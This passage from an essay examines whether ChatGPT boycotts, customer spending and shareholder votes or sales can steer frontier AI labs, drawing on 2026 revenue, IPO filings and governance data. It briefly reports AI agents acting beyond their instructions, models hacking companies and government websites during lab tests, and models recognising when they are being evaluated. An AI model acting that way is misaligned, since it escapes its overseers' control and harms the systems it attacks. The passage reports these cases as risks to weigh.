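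The changes were a response to the backlash. Altman approached a senior Pentagon official to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and admitted that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". It is much less clear how far customers were responsible. The Decoder notes that OpenAI employees had also publicly questioned the deal. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had become clear over the weekend that the original wording left legitimate questions unanswered. The Pentagon also wanted to reassure people.

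I think customers deserve some credit for the speed of the response, but critics deserve most of the credit for its content.

Cancellations probably helped to make the matter urgent, but a cancelled subscription could not have told OpenAI to add a clause about data brokers.

### What the boycott cost

A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month, so a million cancellations would cost OpenAI $240 million over a year, about 0.5% of its $50 billion revenue run rate at the end of November 2026. Revenue was lower in March, but even at half that rate the loss would have been only about 1%. Cutting the $50 billion by 5% would have required more than 10 million cancellations, roughly a fifth of the 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February.

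The Pentagon deal that people were protesting was worth up to $200 million, which is less than OpenAI would lose in a year if 850,000 subscribers left and stayed away. A company deciding whether to sign one unpopular contract might therefore take a boycott seriously, even if the boycott could never threaten its whole business. However, OpenAI may also have expected the deal to lead to larger ones.

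Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many paying customers left for good. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and a free user who quits costs the company some advertising revenue but saves it computing power. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that consumer use grew across age groups and countries in the first quarter. The report is the company's own, and two of the three months came before the Pentagon deal, so it can't rule out a loss in March.

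Later losses would be hard to blame on the boycott. ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot app users had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to Apptopia figures cited by 9to5Mac, while Google's Gemini gained, as did Elon Musk's Grok (Fortune, 2026). The flat revenue of autumn 2026 followed a disappointing model. There is little sign that the boycott did lasting damage to OpenAI's sales, though it may have sped up the existing decline in market share.

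### Signals to staff and rivals

Supporters of the boycott can accept all this and still think it worked, because the message matters more to them than the lost revenue. *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), an opinion piece republished by TRANSCEND Media Service, urged people to send "a powerful signal to Silicon Valley". QuitGPT's organisers say that combined pressure from the public and employees changes what AI companies do, and they point to resignations at OpenAI since the campaign began.

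The argument is most plausible for staff. A lab can replace a subscriber much more easily than an experienced researcher, and researchers may not want to work for a company that their friends are boycotting. Altman first wrote his admission about the rushed deal for employees, then shared it publicly. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) notes a precedent at Google, where employee protests halted the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. But OpenAI's staff had their own objections to the contract, so it is hard to tell how much the boycott added.

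Rivals could draw opposite lessons. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets Claude's surge as a sign that Anthropic's principles and commercial interests may be better aligned than critics had assumed. Claude's revenue from in-app purchases jumped by 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday. However, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms before it knew that customers would reward it, and it lost government business as a result. Another lab might notice instead that OpenAI got the contract, kept nearly all its users and endured only a bad week. King has suggested that companies facing a boycott might do better to wait until news coverage fades.

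Pi and colleagues examined 43 cases in which people challenged the use of AI, and found that success was often partial or reversible. Organisations sometimes conceded strategically to relieve the pressure, so campaigners had to keep monitoring them after an apparent victory. Such monitoring is difficult with a classified military contract, because customers cannot see how the Pentagon uses the models.

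### Could a boycott slow AI down?

The ChatGPT campaign gives limited support to the preference premise. Some buyers acted on a political objection within hours, but conditions were unusually favorable. Surveillance is a familiar worry, the two companies had taken visibly different positions on the same contract, and anyone who left ChatGPT could easily switch to a comparable chatbot from Anthropic.

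A boycott over research would have few of these advantages. Customers rarely know when a lab starts training a more dangerous model or cuts short its safety tests, and they would need a way to tell whether a competitor was more careful. OpenAI's concession concerned what one customer could do with existing models, and did not change what the company trained, how quickly it worked or what precautions it took against a catastrophe.

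Switching from ChatGPT to Claude would not help people who want the whole industry to slow down, because Claude also comes from a frontier lab. If a million subscribers moved to a Claude plan at the same price, $240 million a year would go from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the two labs together would have as much to spend on more capable models as before. To reduce that total, the protesters would have to give up both products and persuade enough other people not to take their place.

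## How far customers' spending reaches a lab's strategy

A boycott mostly moves money from one lab to another, and ordinary shopping around does the same on a much larger scale. The transmission premise is that such spending changes labs' decisions in the direction customers intend. The premise fits some decisions quite well and others badly.

### Product decisions and strategic decisions

Product decisions cover what customers experience when they use a model, such as its features, price and tone, and whether it shows ads. Strategic decisions cover what a lab trains next, how fast it works, which models it keeps for its own staff and when it stops.

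Customers can affect a product decision in a few steps. They stop using a feature or move to a cheaper rival, the lab sees usage fall within days, and within weeks it can try a fix and check whether usage recovers. ChatGPT's users got GPT-4o back about that quickly in August 2025. Business customers can respond just as directly. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

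Customers' spending goes through more steps before it affects a strategic decision. Payments add to revenue, and managers use recent revenue to forecast demand. They show the forecast to investors and sign contracts for computing capacity, which Anthropic buys 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. When the capacity arrives, managers divide it between serving customers, training and research. By then each payment has been added to millions of others, and managers can tell from the total only that people wanted more of the product. Customers' money therefore affects the size of a research budget more reliably than it affects what the budget is spent on.

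In the short run, customers may even slow research. Anthropic uses a single pool of computing for everything, and customers want more of it than the company has, so serving them leaves less for training. The effect is probably small and temporary, since the company can rent extra capacity at short notice and customers' payments help it buy more computing later.

### Who pays Anthropic

The prospectus that Anthropic amended on 2 November 2026 gives the clearest public account of who funds a frontier lab. Five unnamed customers supplied about 25% of the company's $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of the year, though none supplied more than 10%. Each of the five paid about $1.7 billion on average, which is about what nine million people would pay for $20 monthly subscriptions over the same period.

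Anthropic's revenue is becoming less concentrated. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of it in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, and by the third quarter of 2026 the top five supplied 21%. About 250 organisations now spend at least $10 million a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Usage charges bring in 79% of revenue and subscriptions 21%, so most of the money comes from customers who can spend less without cancelling.

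A customer worth $1.7 billion can also call a senior manager and explain what it wants, so it can influence a lab by asking for changes as well as by leaving. Such customers appear to want capable models at low prices. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, says in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet on one lab, because another may jump ahead. There is little public evidence that any large customer has asked a lab to train more slowly.

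Some customer spending rewards a lab for not enforcing its own rules. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of those breaches may have been harmless, but the company loses sales whenever it enforces its rules.

Anthropic also hears from many customers only indirectly. In 2025 it made 47% of its sales through Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Those companies collect payment for these sales, and they also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it.

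### Why fixed commitments push a lab to grow

By 2 November, Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year of 30 September and $447.5 billion before 2031, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic had far less contracted revenue still to come, $13.8 billion at the end of September. If its revenue in each of the next four quarters matched that of the third quarter of 2026, it would total $68 billion, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due in that year.

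Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these contracts. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the computers, unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

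Falling sales reduce a lab's profit much more when its costs are fixed. Suppose a lab has $100 of revenue and $80 of costs. If it pays for computing only as customers use it, a 20% fall in sales also cuts costs by 20%, and profit drops from $20 to $16. If the lab owes the $80 regardless of sales, the same fall eliminates the profit.

That should make managers more attentive to customers, which seems to support the transmission premise. However, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. A lab that believes this will probably respond to lost sales by releasing a better model, even if the customers left because AI was moving too fast.

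The contracts leave Anthropic free to use the computers to test models for longer, or to serve more people with models it already has. According to The Tech Portal, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover nearly two years of commitments at the coming year's rate. A short pause would not bankrupt it, but a long one would be much harder to afford, because it would still have to pay most of its bills while customers were free to leave.

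### OpenAI's disputed revenue

OpenAI's finances are harder to see because it filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and then postponed its listing. Its products reach more than a billion people a week and more than two million businesses, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, but no public filing shows how much its largest customers pay.

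Even OpenAI's total revenue is disputed. In late September 2026, several outlets put its annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in October that it was almost $50 billion. The same person attributed the higher figure to an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners that OpenAI leaves out.

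Other accounts differ. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that CNBC put the higher figure at $68 billion, and that CNBC's source said it counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, investors reached $68 billion by taking a run rate of $40 billion for August and adding 70% growth that OpenAI had mentioned. The Paypers reports that OpenAI presented $50 billion as its current rate and $70 billion as a projection for the end of the year.

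These explanations do not fully agree, but all are consistent with about $50 billion by OpenAI's own method, so that is the safer figure. Quarterly revenue gives a somewhat firmer comparison. OpenAI reported $6.7 billion for the second quarter of 2026, compared with Anthropic's $11.5 billion, although the two companies treat partner sales differently.

The $20 billion gap between the two estimates is more than 80 times what OpenAI would lose in a year if customers cancelled a million ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. Outsiders have almost no chance of detecting a customer protest of that size in the company's reported revenue.

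### Work that customers never see

Customers have little influence over much of what a lab does, partly because investors pay for research before anyone can buy the results. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 to finance its initial research. As late as the first half of 2025, it spent $2.33 billion on computing, about twice its revenue of $1.16 billion. A year later, revenue for the half-year was $16.29 billion and computing cost $8.95 billion, so customers have much more financial influence than they used to. But Anthropic has to commit to the next, larger generation of computers before it knows who will pay for them. Customers also matter indirectly, because investors study current sales, but investors are mostly buying a share of future sales, often to people who are not yet customers and so can't put pressure on the lab by cancelling.

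Labs also use their own models. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. It also reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase. Customers can't refuse to buy a model that only a lab's staff use, but such a model can still do harm. The Los Angeles Times describes incidents in which AI models hacked companies and broke into government websites during the labs' own tests.

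Anthropic also expects AI to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the stages. Early chatbots wrote short code snippets for staff to copy, later agents edited whole files, and current ones run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, "closing the loop", agents would build and train the models themselves. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan and claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warns investors that models could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate.

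Automating AI research would weaken customers' influence further, because a model that is good at this research is valuable to a lab even if nobody else pays for it. Suppose a lab could earn $1 billion by selling access to a new model, or use the same computers to run it internally and save $3 billion in research costs. The lab would do better to keep the model to itself, and a boycott that halved the income from sales would give it more reason to do so.

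Customers helped bring this about without meaning to. Businesses paid for agents that could write and test software, and AI research requires much the same skills.

### What moved the labs in 2025 and 2026

Five decisions or groups of decisions from these two years give some idea of how far customers' influence extends. The judgements in the last column are tentative because only the companies' managers know how they weighed their reasons.

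| Decision | Reason the company gave | Customers' likely part |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs' shift towards coding and business products | No single reason, but both point to growing business use | Large |
| Both labs' price cuts | OpenAI says they increased usage; Anthropic cites efficiency and says it kept its margins | Large |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Its agents had behaved in unintended ways, and it needed new safeguards | Small |
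| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet its safety standards | Small, perhaps through fear of losing trust |
| Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone | A pause would need other leading labs to stop too | Large, but not as customers intended |

Coding is the best evidence that customers' spending can influence a lab's strategy. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from nearly $1 billion in December 2024 to $3 billion at the end of May 2025, with strong business demand for code generation, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. At the time, OpenAI still depended mainly on ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic had launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with one coding agent in April and another in May. Anthropic reported that Claude Code alone had annualized revenue above $2.5 billion by February 2026. Two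 months later, Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, by the payments firm Ramp's count. By August, demand for coding software was also driving OpenAI's growth.

The move into coding affected which skills the labs trained into their models and where they put their staff and computers, so customers influenced at least one strategic decision. The Information reported that OpenAI also decided in March 2026 to shut down its Sora video app, which fits a move towards business products but doesn't prove one. The labs may have wanted coding models anyway, to speed up their own research, and OpenAI's first coding agent came too soon after Claude Code to be simply a response to its sales. Research and revenue probably both motivated the labs, but they seem unlikely to have gone so far into coding without billions of dollars from programmers.

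OpenAI cut some prices to compete because customers could move to cheaper models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic estimates that its own cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Buyers wanted lower prices and got them, as consumer sovereignty predicts.

Customer pressure explains OpenAI's pauses much less well. The company stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Its sales run rate was rising at the time, from about $40 billion in August to nearly $50 billion in September, so following customers' spending alone would have meant carrying on.

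It is harder to tell whether customers' spending influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses do not want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and OpenAI's managers may well have thought about the contracts they would lose after a serious incident. But they acted on the company's own test results, before any customer could complain, and they also had to consider regulators, staff and the danger itself. The decision at least shows that competition doesn't rule out costly precautions.

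Anthropic's position is the most revealing about speed. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the company's chief executive published an essay in September that called for the industry to slow down and proposed three steps. Anthropic would take only one of them by itself, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Ten days after the essay, the company released a new version of its Opus model.

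A second essay had appeared by early December. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), it set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic also took some voluntary action. The company may therefore have become more willing to act before its rivals. A legal speed limit would still fit its earlier position, because the limit would bind rivals too.

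### Would customers wait for a slower lab?

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition in July 2026 acknowledging that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Customers play a part in this problem.

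Suppose two labs each earn $50 billion a year. A lab that races spends an extra $10 billion, and if its rival goes slowly, $20 billion of the rival's customers switch to the better model. One lab's earnings then depend on both labs' choices:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows down** | $50 billion | $30 billion |
| **Lab races** | $60 billion | $40 billion |

Each lab earns $10 billion more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and earn $40 billion each, although they could have earned $50 billion each and had a safer industry if neither had raced. This happens even if no customer wants a race, as long as $20 billion of spending goes to whichever model is better.

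If customers would move only $5 billion of their spending to the faster lab, a lab that raced would spend $10 billion to gain $5 billion, and both labs would do better to slow down. Customers who stayed with a lab that fell a little behind could therefore make slowing down more profitable than racing, without organising a boycott or agreeing on a demand.

At present, many customers probably wouldn't choose a lab whose models had fallen behind. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz links the drop mainly to weaker models, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, so Anthropic lost potential new business more than existing business. But the episode lasted only a few months, and a lab that slowed down on purpose might stay behind for much longer.

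Trust might make customers more patient. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising, and it told investors that it believes the market will reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's aim as a "race to the top" in which labs compete on safety. A good argument for this is that an agent which ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A bank that pays extra for a dependable agent therefore also helps pay for research into controlling AI.

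There is little evidence that customers' spending steers a lab's strategy. Anthropic describes the returns on its safety spending as unclear. According to Wang and Soni, only about 6% of the computing it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Customers can also reward only the good behaviour they see. Anthropic warns that its models may recognise when it is evaluating them, which limits its ability to judge their safety, and customers are unlikely to judge it any better.

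Airlines know far more about aircraft than most businesses know about AI, and they have strong reasons to want safe ones. Yet Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recounts how pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a race for market share and investors' cash is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Amodei disagrees with him about a good deal, but also writes that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, and that investing in prevention will not be enough unless labs also slow down.

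## Whether shareholders can steer by selling or voting

Shareholders own part of a lab, so they might seem to have a better chance of changing its strategy than customers, who can stop paying it. Since November 2026 anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy shares in Anthropic, and many more people own shares in Alphabet, Amazon or Meta through a pension or an index fund. An investor who dislikes what these companies do with AI can sell their shares or vote with them. For ordinary investors, the transmission premise holds only if selling or voting changes what the company does.

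### What happens when an investor sells

Suppose a teacher sells $1,000 of Alphabet shares in protest at its AI research. Another investor pays her for them, so Alphabet has as much to spend as before. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that such a sale can affect the company in only two ways. The new owner might press the company to behave better, but this is unlikely because the teacher sold out of a stronger concern than most investors have. Or the sale might raise the company's cost of capital, which is the return investors require for funding it.

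The teacher has to accept a slightly lower price to find a buyer. A buyer who pays less for the same future profits earns a higher return, and the company must then offer that higher return whenever it raises money. Some projects are then no longer worth funding. The size of this effect depends on how far the price has to fall. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that the shares ethical investors avoid behave so much like other shares that some people will hold more of them "for almost no inducement".

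Berk and van Binsbergen estimate the rise in the avoided companies' cost of capital, relative to other companies', as roughly:

M × V × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

M is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, and V is the avoided companies' share of the stock market's value. γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to those who refuse to own these companies, so γ / (1 − γ) is the ratio of the money that leaves to the money that stays to buy the shares. ρ is the correlation between the returns on the avoided companies and on the rest of the market. When the two groups rise and fall together, ρ is close to 1 and the last term is small, because the remaining investors can swap one group for the other without much extra risk.

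For American companies that a leading ethical index leaves out, they set M at 6%, V at 27%, γ at 2% and ρ at 0.93. The result is about 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which would cost a company about $440,000 a year on $10 billion of new capital.

AI companies might be harder to replace in a portfolio. Suppose they make up 20% of the market, investors with 5% of all wealth refuse to hold them, and the correlation is only 0.7. The formula then gives 3.2 basis points, or $3.2 million a year on $10 billion. The formula assumes that the avoided shares are about as volatile as the market. If they were twice as volatile, the effect would be four times as large, but $13 million a year would probably still not stop a $10 billion data centre.

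Berk and van Binsbergen think that ethical investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices changed by about a quarter of a percent when companies joined or left the index, a change they could not distinguish from zero. But several recent studies suggest that investors worried about the climate have already changed what clean and dirty companies pay for capital.

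Some AI developers hardly need new money from shareholders. Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion in cash in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The company spent $91.4 billion on data centres and other capital assets, and $45.7 billion buying back its own shares. A lower share price would have let it buy back more shares for the same money.

When Anthropic sells new shares, an investor who refuses to buy them withholds money from the company directly. But Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to buy instead whenever a project looks profitable. The Tech Portal reports that demand in November was high enough for Anthropic to increase its offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million. The company could also become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares, whatever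 their investors think of AI.

### When less capital makes a company worse

Even if enough investors sold their shares to make a company's capital more expensive, the company might not behave any better. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found that companies with high greenhouse gas emissions became dirtier when their capital became more expensive. Cheaper capital made almost no difference to the emissions of clean companies, which had little left to cut.

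They illustrate this with two American companies. Travelers, an insurer, emitted 33,477 tons of carbon in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which supplies heavy building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. An ethical fund would normally buy Travelers and avoid Martin Marietta. Yet Martin Marietta could cut emissions more by reducing its own by 1% than Travelers could by eliminating all of its own. Martin Marietta had also made costly investments in cleaner cement, and if it ran short of money and reversed them, its emissions would rise by about a million tons.

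Business conditions might affect both a company's emissions and its financing costs, so Hartzmark and Shue used three tests to isolate the effect of the cost of capital. The first used direct estimates of that cost. The second used heavily indebted companies, whose financing becomes much easier when their industry recovers. The third used companies that pay high dividends, which can raise money more cheaply when investors favor dividends. In all three tests, dirty companies' emissions responded strongly to the cost of capital, while clean companies' emissions hardly changed.

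The likely reason is that precautions cost money now and pay off later, as does some safety work on AI. Suppose a lab can either release a model now and earn $100 million a year from now, or test it for another year and earn $112 million two years from now, because fewer customers leave after accidents. If investors require an annual return of 10%, the early release is worth $90.9 million today and the later one $92.6 million, so the lab waits. At 15%, they are worth $87.0 million and $84.7 million, so the lab skips the extra testing.

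In this example, though, the lab would keep waiting until its cost of capital reached 12%, a rise of 200 basis points. That is far more than Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate, so divestment at its present scale is probably too weak to do much harm or good.

The comparison with cement is also imperfect, because a cement maker short of money can go on making cement the old way, while a lab short of money can't train as large a model. Someone who mainly wants AI to advance more slowly might accept less testing in return. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that investors have different goals, and that their finding doesn't prove that avoiding dirty companies is harmful overall.

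### Why a vote can do more than a sale

Shareholders who vote don't have to move a price. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare the two methods in a model where a company can avoid doing harm h to outsiders by paying a cost d. Each investor gives the welfare of other people a weight λ, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone who values a stranger's dollar as much as their own. An investor who owns a fraction s of the company votes for the precaution if:

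λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

An investor votes for a precaution if its net benefit to others, multiplied by how much the investor cares about other people, exceeds the investor's own share of the cost. The net benefit is the harm avoided minus the cost to the other shareholders. Someone who owns a tiny part of the company bears almost none of the cost, so even a slight concern for others is enough to make them support any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

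Broccardo and colleagues apply this to the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic waste product into the Ohio River rather than incinerate it. Incineration would have cost $19 million and prevented about $350 million of harm. An investor with a diversified portfolio worth $500,000 would have lost about 19 cents by voting for incineration. The Bronfman family, which owned around 20% of the company, would have lost $3.8 million. They would have favoured incineration only if they valued preventing a dollar of harm to others at more than about one cent. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family had any part in the decision.

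Selling requires much more concern for other people than voting does, because sellers give up a profitable investment that everyone else can keep. In the model, nobody sells unless some investors care enough to bear about three quarters of the cost of the precaution on their own. On DuPont's figures, they would have to value a dollar of harm to strangers at four cents or more. Even then, selfish investors buy much of what the others sell. A vote works more like a tax, since every shareholder pays for the precaution once a majority chooses it.

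If most shareholders are entirely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling is the better method. Selling is also better for publicity, because newspapers may cover a vote twice, when someone calls it and when the result comes in, but can write a new story each time a famous investor sells. A committed minority may therefore have good reason to prefer selling.

The case for voting depends on the vote being binding and on everyone knowing how large the harm and the cost are. AI meets these conditions rather poorly. Researchers could estimate DuPont's figures from court documents, but nobody has comparably reliable figures for the harm that three more months of testing would prevent at a frontier lab. A shareholder who cares about strangers will still vote against the testing if she thinks the danger is small.

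Most people own shares through mutual and pension funds, which cast the votes for them. Fund managers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, and if they take that to mean only financial interests, they ignore the clients' other concerns when they vote. Some funds have started to ask clients how to vote, or to let them vote directly. A client can also move to a fund that votes the way she wants. Broccardo and colleagues think this works better than selling a company's shares, because it moves money, and the votes that go with it, from the first fund to the second.

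### AI on the ballot

Shareholders of an American company can put requests to the board and vote on them at the annual meeting. The board can usually decline a request even if it passes, so these votes are weaker than the binding ones in the model. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that most AI proposals that reached a vote were at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. It found that average support for these proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

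The main proposals of 2026 were:

| Company | Request | Votes in favour | Estimated support among outside holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of using outside data to train AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 5% |
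| Meta | Report on the risks of using outside data to train AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Meta | Proposal on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | At least 17% |
| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% | No founder control |
| Amazon | Create an AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% | No founder control |

The Alphabet estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, which assumes that insiders cast all the company's ten-vote shares against each proposal. The Meta estimates are based on the results in corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* and assume that the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, cast his 60.8% of the votes against and that everyone else voted. If some outside holders didn't vote, support among those who did was higher than estimated.

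Average support probably fell between 2025 and 2026 more because the proposals changed than because investors changed their minds. Support for the requests about training data hardly moved at Alphabet or Meta, and support for Amazon's climate request slipped only from 20.1% to 18.4%. Unpopular new proposals, such as the one on water at Alphabet, pulled the average down. The steeper fall after 2024 may have the same cause, or investors may have lost interest.

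In June 2025 Alphabet's shareholders voted down three requests for reports on AI's risks to free speech, public welfare and human rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). A request for an independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights won 14.3% of the vote, according to the investor network PRI. If insiders held the same share of the vote then as in 2026, about 44% of outside shareholders' votes were in favour.

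Most of these proposals asked for a report, and none asked a company to train models more slowly or test them for longer. Alphabet's board opposed all of those on its 2026 ballot, usually arguing that its existing policies or reports already covered the subject. The closest thing to a concession was a new Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board cited when it opposed the request about AI oversight. But Alphabet had created the committee in October 2025, months before the vote, and it met only once that year. It is hard to tell whether shareholders had anything to do with its creation.

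Founders' votes made these defeats much larger, but the proposals would have lost anyway. None of the AI requests at Alphabet won a majority of outside votes even by the estimates above, and Amazon has no special founders' shares. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proposer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. The votes are weak evidence of what the teacher with an index fund wants, though, because her fund manager probably voted on her behalf.

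Companies that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot used to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, whether it would object. In November 2025 the SEC announced that it would stop reviewing most of these requests for the 2026 season. Investors worried that companies would exclude many more proposals, but Alphabet tried to exclude only one, the same number as the year before, and Meta tried to exclude none.

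At Amazon the change seems to have mattered more. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed with the company on five, the sponsors withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. It is unclear how many of the seven concerned AI.

Founders' votes can also prevent a second vote on a proposal. Under SEC rules, a company can refuse to hold another vote on a proposal that got less than 5% support the first time. The Alphabet proposal about the audit committee won an estimated 11.5% of outside votes but only 3.7% of the total.

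### Who can outvote whom

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Class B makes up 6.9% of the company's shares but has 58.9% of the votes. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control nearly 53% of the votes, while BlackRock, the largest outside holder, has 2.5%. The company pays its staff in Class C shares, so it can issue more of them without weakening the founders' control.

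Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through a similar class of ten-vote shares. Founders own less than 20% of the economic value of either company. Elon Musk likewise controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June 2026. OpenAI restructured in 2025 but has not listed its shares, so it has no public shareholders.

Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta have asked for every share to carry one vote, which would remove the founders' extra votes. In 2026 the proposal won 31.1% of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta. Without the insiders' votes, it would have won an estimated 96% at Alphabet and at least two thirds at Meta, so the founders' extra votes in effect defeated it.

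Anthropic's founders have even firmer control, because issuing new shares doesn't dilute their 50.1% of the votes. An investor who bought every public share still couldn't win an ordinary vote against them. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds another special share that carries no claim on profits but lets it elect four of the seven directors, and public shareholders can't outvote it either.

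Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, which they get almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The founders' share will eventually lapse, and the Class E shares will expire with it. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks the Trust looks more like a good governance body than one devoted to AI safety.

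### Pressure for caution and pressure for profit

Shares like these stop outside investors from forcing a company to be either more or less careful. Broccardo and colleagues describe how a takeover could make a company less careful even if most shareholders wanted caution. Suppose a company's shares are worth $90 if it takes an expensive precaution and $100 if it doesn't. A bidder offers $94 a share and announces that, once it has a majority, it will force out the remaining shareholders at $92.

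Each small shareholder knows her decision won't determine whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds, selling gets her $94 instead of $92, and if it fails, she has sold a $90 share for $94. So everyone sells, including people who would have voted against the bid, and the new owner drops the precaution. Court rulings and other defences have made such takeovers difficult in the United States when a majority objects. A bid for Anthropic would fail even without those defences, because the bidder could not buy the founders' 50.1% on the market.

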